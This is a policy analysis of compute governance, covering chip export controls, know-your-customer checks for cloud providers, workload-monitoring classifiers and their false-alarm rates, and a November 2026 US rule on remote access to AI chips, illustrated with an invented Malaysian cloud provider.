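# Surveillance, abuse and centralization: the risks of governing AI through computing power, and how to limit them

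## What compute governance is, and the harm it can do

Compute governance means using control over computing power to learn about, steer or restrict how AI is developed and used. "Compute" covers both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Governments practise compute governance when they license exports of AI chips or buy chips for their universities. The best-known case began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the chips most useful for AI.

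Supporters of compute governance fear that powerful AI could help someone design a pathogen or break into critical computer systems, and they consider chips much easier to govern than software. Critics answer that whoever controls the chips can also spy on the people who use them, put pressure on the companies and countries that depend on them, and keep newcomers out. Both can be right about the same measure, since a small change in its design may decide whether it does more good than harm.

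In this report, an AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. The term excludes gaming and phone chips unless they are named. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power in its data centres. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. US export officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

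### Why chips make a convenient lever

Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has a copy can share more. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time, and whoever houses it can disconnect it.

AI chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips. Such a site needs building permits and a large power supply. Frontier developers need sites like this because the compute used for notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in thirteen years. Officials can also count chips and look up their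 speed, which nobody can do with talent.

The supply chain for AI computing power is also concentrated in a few companies, so a government with power over one of them has some power over everyone who depends on it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud rental outside China.

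Compute governance becomes less effective over time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, and some specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 FLOP to train, at least 200 times less than GPT-4. Running a copy of a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as more compute keeps improving models, so a regulator can keep monitoring them. That seems right. To keep control of one fixed ability, however, a regulator will have to cover smaller and smaller users each year, and the harms will grow as it does.

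### Four powers, and the harm that goes with each

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governing AI into visibility, allocation and enforcement. When judging harm, it helps to split enforcement in two, because refusing to sell someone a chip differs from disabling one their business already runs on. The four resulting powers are to monitor compute, ration it, refuse to sell it and switch it off.

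Compute governance can let officials see who has chips and how they are used, through chip registries, location checks, reports by cloud providers, or monitoring of workloads (the jobs a computer runs, such as training a model or answering users' queries). Even crude records are revealing, because a data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that training and everyday use leave different traces, since a model that serves the public needs constant traffic, while training mostly reads data stored on site. The harm is surveillance. Crude records expose companies, whose rivals would like to know what they are building. If the monitor can also read the content, the surveillance extends to everyone whose questions pass through the data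 centre.

**Rationing compute** means deciding who gets scarce chips first. It can help those with less access. The United States and Britain, for example, set up public computing pools partly because academics could not keep pace with industry. But the quickest way for a government to fund research computing is to buy credits from the big cloud companies, which strengthens those companies. More ambitiously, a government or alliance could hold a large reserve of chips and use it to speed up or slow down AI progress. Whoever ran the reserve would be choosing which companies succeed, intentionally or not. Rationing can therefore entrench dominant companies and centralize power.

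Export licensing gives officials **the power to refuse**, and so would a rule that let cloud providers rent large amounts of compute only to customers who had passed an audit. Because officials decide before any misconduct has occurred, they need no evidence of it to refuse. That makes abuse easy to disguise. A ministry can turn down a critic, or a country with which it has an unrelated quarrel, and cite security. Slow applications also entrench firms with legal departments, which survive the delay better than firms without them.

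Remote shut-off lets someone other than the owner disable or slow a chip. A buyer who is refused chips can look for another seller, but an owner whose chips can be shut off remotely must stay on good terms with whoever controls the switch for as long as the chips are in use. Whoever controls it can benefit from the threat without ever carrying it out. Sastry and colleagues add that such a switch also gives others a way to control or manipulate the hardware.

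Nearly every scheme for refusing customers or switching off chips also brings some power to monitor, because an official cannot refuse a forbidden customer without finding out who the customer is. Monitoring mostly does not require the power to refuse or switch off. A registry of chips does not let anyone stop them, although someone who wanted to stop them would ask for a registry first.

### What the supporters warned about

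Supporters of compute governance raise these concerns too. The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues is the main statement of the case for compute governance, and it has a long section on how the idea could go wrong. Sastry and colleagues put the threat to personal privacy first. Most of economic, social, political and medical life now relies on computing, so almost any record of computing may expose something private. They were thinking of measures they had sketched themselves, including reports by cloud providers on their customers.

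Compute governance could also expose commercial and strategic secrets. AI developers increasingly conceal how much compute a model took, and sometimes only a few employees know the details that a regulator would request. Once the regulator has those details, spies could steal them from either the regulator or the developer. A leak could show a rival company or state how much it must spend to catch up, which would defeat one purpose of the control.

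On the economic cost, Sastry and colleagues take up an argument from critics such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer that digital technology grew quickly because people could mostly use computers without asking permission. The digital economy made up about 10% of US output, so rules that slow it are expensive. A threshold that covers almost no one today may cover a sizeable part of the industry later, because everyone's use of compute is rising.

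Their last warning concerns concentrated power. Companies may capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Governments that centralize control have historically suppressed dissent and made bad economic decisions. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) repeat the warning in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that officials would have more opportunities for corruption, and conclude that "some things are better ungoverned."

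These warnings deserve some weight because they go against their authors' interests. But they rest mostly on analogies with the history of centralized states and with other technologies, because in 2024 hardly anyone had experience of compute controls beyond chip exports. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say in their summary that suspicion about this is healthy. The paper also only partly compares public power over compute with private power, which is already concentrated in a handful of companies. Sastry and colleagues observe that these companies do not seem to use it for political ends, but allow that they might in future. A new public power therefore has to be judged against these private chokepoints, and in some cases it will add to them.

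### How few chips are involved

Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips (those made with a 7-nanometre or finer process) and about 0.00026% of all chips, roughly 1 in 400,000. This is one reason to fear general surveillance less. A control that applies only to AI chips leaves out practically every phone, laptop, car and washing machine, and finding out who is training a frontier model doesn't require inspecting home computers.

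The estimate predates the AI boom. Nvidia's data-centre revenue nearly quadrupled in one year around 2023, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues. But even if the share had grown tenfold, it would be about 1 in 40,000, and the argument would still hold.

A better objection is that a count of chips is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Most AI computing goes on inference, which means running finished models for users. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate of 90%. One data centre may handle the letters, medical worries and business plans of millions of people who own no AI chip. So the count is good evidence that compute governance need not reach into people's own devices, but it doesn't show what a monitor inside the data centre could read.

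### Which controls exist in December 2026

The controls now in force are mostly American and mostly concern exports. Exporters need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Since 19 November they have also needed one for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The same interim rule, detailed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for any data centre that the exporter knows provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A similar American reporting duty, with a threshold of 10^26, ended when President Trump revoked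 the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025. Nvidia has added a requirement of its own, announcing on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) must run its location-reporting tool. It has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Other measures await a vote in Congress. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track exported chips, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger part in changes to export rules, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach these three bills to the annual defence bill, but they are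 not yet law. A fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over the renting of chips from abroad, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. Remote shut-off, chip licences (signed digital permissions without which a chip will not run) and government monitoring of workloads remain proposals.

### An invented provider, and the questions to ask

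An invented company, the Malaysian provider, can illustrate what a control would do. It is a neocloud with its headquarters and only data centre in Malaysia, where it rents out 4,000 H100s (about 64 million TPP) to three customers. The chips draw about 5 megawatts. If a training run gets about 30% of a chip's peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, the whole data centre would need about 195 days to train a model the size of GPT-4.

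| Customer | Chips | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| University research group | 64 | 1 million |
| Start-up with a Chinese parent company | 800 | 12.8 million |
| Large US developer | 2,000 | 32 million |
| Not rented out | 1,136 | 18.2 million |

The start-up is about fifty chips over the threshold in the November rule. The university group would need more than thirty years to do the same training run, so it is very far from the frontier. The US developer has the most computing power and probably the most secrets. All three share a building, so a measure aimed at one can easily affect the other two.

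Anyone assessing a proposed control can work through these questions in order:

1. What would monitoring the workloads reveal, and would it expose only the provider's customers or their users as well?
2. Whom must the provider identify, and how far up a chain of owners must it look?
3. Who could find out where the 4,000 chips are, and could anyone switch them off?
4. What else might a government demand in exchange for permission to buy or run the chips?
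5. What does compliance cost the start-up, compared with the large developer?
6. Does the control leave one body in charge, and if that body misbehaves, who can overrule it?
7. Can the university group still do its research?
8. What becomes of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run?
9. Would a narrower rule do the job, with fewer chips, a higher threshold or an expiry date?
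10. Can the provider prove that it complied without showing anyone its customers' work?
11. Which laws bind the people who hold the power, and who enforces those laws?
12. How much of each answer rests on things that have happened, and how much on forecasts?

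## Check what workload monitoring would reveal

The Malaysian provider already knows a good deal about its three customers because it has to bill them and keep their machines running. A government that wanted to monitor workloads could therefore start by asking for records that already exist. The harm would depend mostly on how detailed the records are and who is allowed to keep them.

### What a provider already records

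Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers should help regulators by keeping records, checking what large customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. To see whether this is practical, they read providers' privacy policies and held six interviews with providers about the data they collect.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
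|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, bank card, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Data-centre readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Content | Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

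The customer details can be quite personal, and may include identity documents and web cookies that show which sites someone visited before. Chip readings are patchier because some customers rent the bare machine and supply all the software, so the provider can observe little more than the network.

Providers design their services so that they normally can't inspect the content of a customer's workload. They therefore can't tell which data a model learned from, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or what the public typed into a chatbot. But they make exceptions when they need to look to keep the cluster working properly, or when the law compels them. Customers are relying partly on engineering and partly on the provider's word, unless they use something like a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read.

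### What the bill gives away

Billing data is enough to put an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. The most computing the customer could have done is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and by the time the customer had them. The large US developer in the invented example rents 2,000 H100s, which together can do about 2 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 58 days at full speed to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about 195 days at a more realistic 30% of peak.

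A regulator who wants to know whether a customer could have crossed a compute threshold often needs only the invoice. But the invoice doesn't show how the customer divided up the computing. Six months on 2,000 chips might mean one big training run, fifty small ones, or a chatbot with many users. To tell these apart, someone has to look at how the machines behaved.

### How a classifier tells jobs apart

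A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. It can sort workloads because different jobs use machines differently. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between servers, whereas the load on a model that serves the public rises and falls with demand. Scientific simulations mostly use higher-precision numbers than AI does, which also helps to distinguish them.

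The usually quoted accuracy figure of about 95% comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released data on 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled themselves, covering ten types of neural network in 26 variants. For each chip they had seven readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use, taken about nine times a second. They reduced one minute of this data to 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varied and how the readings moved together, and trained a classifier to name the variant. It was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time on the first minute, probably because most jobs start by loading data.

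Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised whole jobs instead of single minutes and got above 95% accuracy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, misreads this as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training. Every job in the data was AI training, so the classifier learned to tell familiar neural networks apart, not to tell a training run from a weather simulation or a chatbot. The data also came from one model of chip, and the users were the researchers themselves, who had no reason to hide anything. Weiss and colleagues also seem to have divided their data by chip instead of by job. If so, a job that ran on several chips could appear in both the data the classifier learned from and the test data, which would inflate the score.

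In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether chips' built-in readings can distinguish training from other work, which is the question regulators care about. They did so with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar jobs, including disguised ones.

The MIT result is therefore weaker evidence about detection than it sounds, but it is stronger evidence about privacy. A minute of readings, which contained no code or data, was usually enough to identify which network someone was training. This worked for a known list of networks, which would not include a company's unpublished design. But a company may well want to hide that it is training a standard network.

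### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate, both on the jobs a regulator wants to find and on all others. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 100 are of the kind sought, the classifier catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 jobs. Of the 590 flags, 495, or about 84%, are mistakes.

In general, if a share p of jobs are of the kind sought, and the classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

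share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

At 98.2% instead of 95%, about 64% of the flags would still be wrong. The classifier would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 innocent jobs for even half of its flags to be right, while still catching 95 of the 100. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99% of these jobs.

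Heim and colleagues accept that a 5% error rate may be far too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. They also point out that the research used a narrow range of hardware and more standardised software than real customers do. Detection from power readings alone is even less certain, since Ansari found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. Researchers are beginning to collect the data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports recordings of seventeen open-weight models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work, made with a probe attached to a single chip's power supply.

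False alarms affect privacy as well as fairness. When the classifier flags a job, someone has to find out what it was, and the obvious way is to ask the customer to explain or show it. A system that reads only power and memory use could therefore lead to hundreds of requests to see people's work.

A much smaller share of flags would be mistaken if the provider first discarded every job too small to matter. If only 300 of the 10,000 jobs were large enough, and these included all 100 of the kind sought, the classifier would flag 95 of the jobs sought and 10 others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be a mistake. The provider can filter jobs by size using its billing data, without monitoring anyone more closely.

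### Who could get hurt

Companies have the most to lose from the ordinary records. A rival who saw the log of one training run would know when it started, how many chips it used, how long it lasted and whether the developer had to stop and restart it. The cloud provider might itself be a rival, since several cloud companies also develop AI models. More detailed measurements would reveal more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which observers recovered a model's architecture and settings from a chip's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic.

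Individuals are safer, as long as the monitor doesn't open the content. However, detailed readings can sometimes reveal content too. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites two studies that reconstructed users' text from the routing inside "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. An ordinary usage log doesn't include routing, but a regulator who kept asking for more detailed readings, on the grounds that none of them was content, could end up with something close to content.

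Governments would want the records too. Heim and colleagues expect competition between the US and China to give governments strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme. They note that US authorities used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2022 to order Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence work on request. Neither example involves chip records, but both show that a government can override a provider's promise of confidentiality. The Malaysian provider has a large American developer and a Chinese-owned start-up in the same building, so at least two foreign governments would have a reason to be interested in its records.

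Thieves could also take this data without a legal order. In 2023 intruders stole 60,000 US State Department emails from Microsoft, a breach that Heim and colleagues cite as a sign that even the largest providers are vulnerable. They judge that good cloud security will probably stop opportunists but not well-resourced experts, such as state hackers. If every provider had to report, the regulator would also hold a single account of who is training what across the whole country, which doesn't exist now.

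Usage records have already undergone function creep, the spread of a power or a body of data to purposes it was not created for. Providers collect them for billing and maintenance, but also use some to market new services and pass some to outside vendors for the same purpose. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), a paper on research competitions for the US Air Force, lists reasons to analyse data-centre logs, such as to cut energy use and to "identify policy violations". Heim and colleagues themselves propose using providers' records to check developers' reports, enforce export controls, trace the cause of accidents, measure environmental impact and plan public spending on computing. Each of these uses is defensible, but each also gives another set of officials a reason to consult the same records and makes it harder to argue for deleting them.

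This evidence is indirect. No government yet monitors workloads, so there is no example of one that began by monitoring training runs and went on to monitor its critics. The concern rests on how people have used similar records and on how little extra effort a new use would take.

### "Only large customers, and the records exist anyway"

Supporters reply that monitoring would cover only large customers. Heim and colleagues want to monitor workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which would leave out nearly everyone who rents chips. European data-protection law is much stricter about information on people than on companies, so a scheme that covers a few corporations should raise fewer legal problems. The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues list is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing.

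This is a good reply, and the false-alarm arithmetic strengthens it, but it has two weaknesses. A few customers can still have millions of users between them, and there is a constant temptation to lower the threshold, because a developer can escape notice by splitting a training run among several providers, much as criminals break up bank deposits to avoid reporting. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run would be difficult. If the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, the developer would have to find more than ten providers, each with an enormous data centre to spare. That seems right for frontier models, but not for a fixed level of ability, which takes less and less computing to reach. Even Heim and colleagues suggest that computing below the threshold could be worth watching, for example to spot trends among customers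 from particular regions.

The early American experience isn't encouraging either. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check the identity of all foreign customers, not just those training large models.

Supporters also reply that providers already hold the records. This is true of billing data and mostly true of data-centre readings, but only some providers keep readings from individual chips, and few count the operations each chip performs. The records are also spread across many companies, each of which sees only its own customers. If regulators or providers pooled them to catch training runs split between providers, as Heim and colleagues suggest providers might do with privacy protections, the combined record would reveal more than any company's does now. The law also often treats a new use of old data as a separate matter. The EU's highest court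 has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States because they did not protect it well enough. Existing records would therefore make monitoring cheap, but it could still cause harm.

Heim and colleagues offer a design that avoids much of the trouble. The provider keeps the detailed records, gives the government anonymous totals, and reports a customer only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The weak point is the reliance on the provider's judgement, because providers will tend to report too much if the law penalizes missed reports but not mistaken ones.

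### What a monitor would learn about the three customers

At the Malaysian provider, the amount a monitor could learn differs a lot from customer to customer.

| Customer | From the bill | From data-centre and chip readings | Only by opening the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| University research group (64 chips) | Who pays, which weeks are busy, that it is nowhere near the frontier | Which standard networks the group trains, and when it is running simulations instead | Unpublished results, any data about research subjects |
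| Start-up with a Chinese parent (800 chips) | Its size and growth, where its staff log in from | Whether it is training models or serving customers, and how fast demand is rising | Its product, its customers' data |
| Large US developer (2,000 chips) | A ceiling on the size of its next model | Start date, length and setbacks of a training run, clues to the model's design | The trained model, its training data, its users' conversations |

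A regulator would learn something useful from the chip readings of the large US developer, the only one of the three that could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a year at a realistic speed. Its readings would also be the most valuable to a spy. For the start-up, an export official could learn most of what he needs from the bill and the company's ownership. An official who still wants its chip readings should have to explain why.

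A monitor that counts jobs and ignores their size would burden the university group most. Suppose the group runs 500 short jobs a month while the US developer runs one long one. A classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 25 of the university's jobs every month, so the group would spend the most time explaining its work despite being the customer least able to do anything dangerous. Because the group is so small, heavy use on one night may also be traceable to a single doctoral student, which would make the record personal data and not just company data.

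The monitor would also learn that 1,136 of the provider's 4,000 chips are not rented out. This gives the provider a reason to cut its prices, which its competitors and customers would want to know.

### Signs of an over-intrusive design

Some warning signs are visible in the text of a proposal, before anyone builds the system:

- The monitor collects chip readings, or asks to see content, when chip-hours would settle the question.
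- It classifies every job, including those of customers who could not reach the threshold in years.
- Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary customers' work, or the only accuracy figure comes from researchers' own jobs.
- A flag leads straight to a penalty or a loss of service, with no human check and no chance for the customer to reply.
- Raw records go to the government as a matter of routine, where a yes or no from the provider would do.
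- The regulator merges named records from many providers into one database.
- The rules set no date for deleting records, or allow officials to use them for any lawful purpose.
- Officials can lower the size limit, or add new kinds of reading, without going back to the legislature.

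## Check who must be identified to rent computing power

A provider knows how much computing a customer bought, but the name on the bill may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or a newly formed company. Identity checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require the seller to find out who the customer is and who owns it. Banks have run such checks for decades to catch money launderers. Several attempts since 2023 to extend them to AI computing in the United States differ greatly in whom they cover and why.

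### From frontier developers to foreign customers

Egan and Heim (2023) made the original proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold that would cover only developers of high-risk frontier models, and to adjust it over time. The scheme would have little effect on small customers, whatever their nationality. Cloud providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would hire people who could design and enforce the scheme with the industry, and it would persuade other countries to adopt something similar so that customers couldn't avoid the rules by renting abroad.

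President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, applied part of this idea to foreigners. It told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained a model that could assist serious cyberattacks, provisionally defined as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rules would also require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

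The rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 kept the reporting duty for large models but extended identity checks to every foreign customer. The checks were broader because the rule also carried out a January 2021 order aimed at hackers who hide behind rented American servers. A hacker needs only one cheap server, so a size threshold would have defeated that order's purpose.

That breadth makes the proposal hard to defend on civil-liberties grounds. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, Americans included. Someone who rents a small server abroad to write about corruption at home would have to give a real name and payment details to a company that must answer to a foreign government, while a hacker could use stolen documents. Cloud companies would have to check very many harmless accounts, and foreign customers who disliked the questions could move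 to a provider outside the United States. Defenders can reply that even false details leave a trail, and that checks make it more expensive to get a new account each time the provider closes an old one. This is a reasonable case for checking suspected hackers, but it has little to do with AI.

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, Commerce had still not issued a final rule. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so checks on foreign cloud customers still had a legal basis, but it removed the order behind the duty to report large training runs.

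Identity checks then came back through export controls. In January, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published a licensing policy for chips sold to China. It requires the buyer to run "rigorous" checks so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. By the end of the year, the same worry about remote use had led to a rule for data centres around the world.

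### Why officials wanted to control renting

The export controls that began in 2022 dealt with selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, had advised that they didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exporting chips to other countries if they were meant "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say expressly whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent.

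National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could then apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. This is a strong argument for controlling rentals. A model trained in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai, and its developer can copy it home over the internet. If the sales ban was meant to limit which models Chinese companies could train, they could get round it by renting. BIS fears that such models could help a hostile state to develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

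The import figures are weaker evidence than the argument itself, because they don't separate chips that Chinese companies rented from chips that were smuggled on to China or used by local businesses. The National Law Review article itself describes some smuggling as likely. Renters are also easier to control than owners, because a provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but nobody can easily recall a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen. Renting undid much of the sales ban, but it left the United States with some influence that it would have lost by allowing outright sales, which is a reason to supervise rentals instead of forbidding them all.

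### What the 2026 rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence for AI chips that the seller knows are going to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

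The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP across all the chips that restricted companies can access. The National Law Review article uses a rating of 15,832 for an H100, so 758 of them pass the threshold, as do only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. This is low compared with the threshold Egan and Heim had in mind. At 30% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need nearly three years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. But BIS is also concerned about running models, and a few hundred chips can do a lot of that.

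**Linked data centres.** A provider can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings that work as one. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a digital connection joins them. How to count customers is less clear. Katten advises providers to track computing for each group of related companies, while WilmerHale describes counting the access of all restricted companies together. Two unrelated Chinese-owned customers with 400 H100s each would therefore pass the threshold on WilmerHale's description but not on Katten's.

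The provider has to trace the customer's chain of owners up to its ultimate parent. A Singapore company is restricted if it belongs to a Dubai holding company that belongs to a group in Shenzhen. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the restrictions through restructurings and spin-offs.

**Customers of customers.** The rule also applies when an unrestricted customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to it. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight quotes this from the rule's introduction and expects it to require more checks. A provider must now ask what its customers sell and to whom.

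Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. The seller must now get information about the data centre's identity checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

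If, after the sale, a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to restricted companies, the rule treats that as a new transfer of the chips. Whoever makes the change then needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this, according to a National Law Review (2026) summary.

Data centres that provided significant computing to restricted companies before the rule was published must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions." WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

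**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content to users. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat, but the seller must still report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made. Katten found a contradiction in the rule, whose introduction also says that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

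BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force. The early reactions come from law firms advising their clients. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres. Several firms also doubt parts of the rule's legal basis.

### What happens to the start-up

The Chinese-owned start-up's 800 H100s are rated at 15,832 TPP each, for a total of 12.67 million, which is just over the threshold. (The 12.8 million given earlier uses a rounded rating.) If the start-up signed its contract before November, the provider has until 17 February to get a licence.

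It could also take back 43 chips. The remaining 757 come to 11.98 million TPP, so the start-up keeps about 95% of its computing power. It could replace the other 43 by renting from an unconnected data centre, since the rule adds up chips only across linked ones. Or it could rent all 800 in the United States. The National Law Review article notes that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

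None of these moves changes who owns the start-up or what it does with the chips. The rule mostly stops a restricted company from assembling a big cluster in one place outside the United States. That is a sensible aim, because training a large model takes many closely connected chips. But the rule does much less to stop the company from running models day to day, because it can easily divide that work among unconnected sites.

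If the start-up does need a licence, BIS will consider the application case by case and could take the start-up's actual business into account. If the start-up only recommends products to online shoppers, it may qualify for the exception, but it would lose the exception if it added a feature that writes the product descriptions.

BIS now says that an older rule, from 2023, has always required a licence when a restricted company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. The start-up has only 20% of the Malaysian provider's chips, but a restricted company could exceed half of a much smaller data centre with far fewer than 758 chips.

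The rule affects the other customers too. If the large US developer supplies a model to a Chinese company, the provider has to work out whether all of the developer's 2,000 chips count towards the threshold, or only those that serve that company. The university group's 64 chips could never pass the threshold alone. But the seller still has to learn whether restricted persons own or control "any" customer of the data centre, so the provider has to find this out for the university as well.

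### What the checks collect, and who keeps it

| Who holds the information | What it would have |
|---|---|
| The data centre | Each customer's owners and ultimate parent, its stated purpose, and its computing across linked sites |
| The chip or server seller | Records of the data centre's checks, including whether restricted persons own or control its customers |
| Lenders, if they follow Katten's advice | Assurances about who the data centre's customers are |
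| BIS | Licence applications, reports on recommender systems, and any records it asks a seller to produce |

Identity checks reveal less than workload monitoring because they don't require access to anyone's code, data or conversations. They mostly concern companies, some of whose owners are already on public registers, but tracing a company's ownership eventually leads to individual people. The check covers ownership or control by persons "located in" a restricted country, which could include a founder's business partner or a private investor who lives in China. Holland & Knight reads it as covering control as well as ownership, so a provider might have to ask for details that are often confidential, such as voting rights, board seats and side agreements.

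The checks are also broader than the restriction they support. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed countries, while the checks cover any direct or indirect ownership or control. A Malaysian company with a small Chinese investor may need no licence, but its provider still has a reason to find out about the investor and record it.

More unusually, the information travels up the supply chain. The Malaysian provider's server supplier probably sells to competing data centres too, and could now learn a good deal about the provider's customers. The presumption of knowledge makes this worse, because a seller that asks for too little information may be breaking US export law. Sellers will therefore ask for too much, which only annoys their customers.

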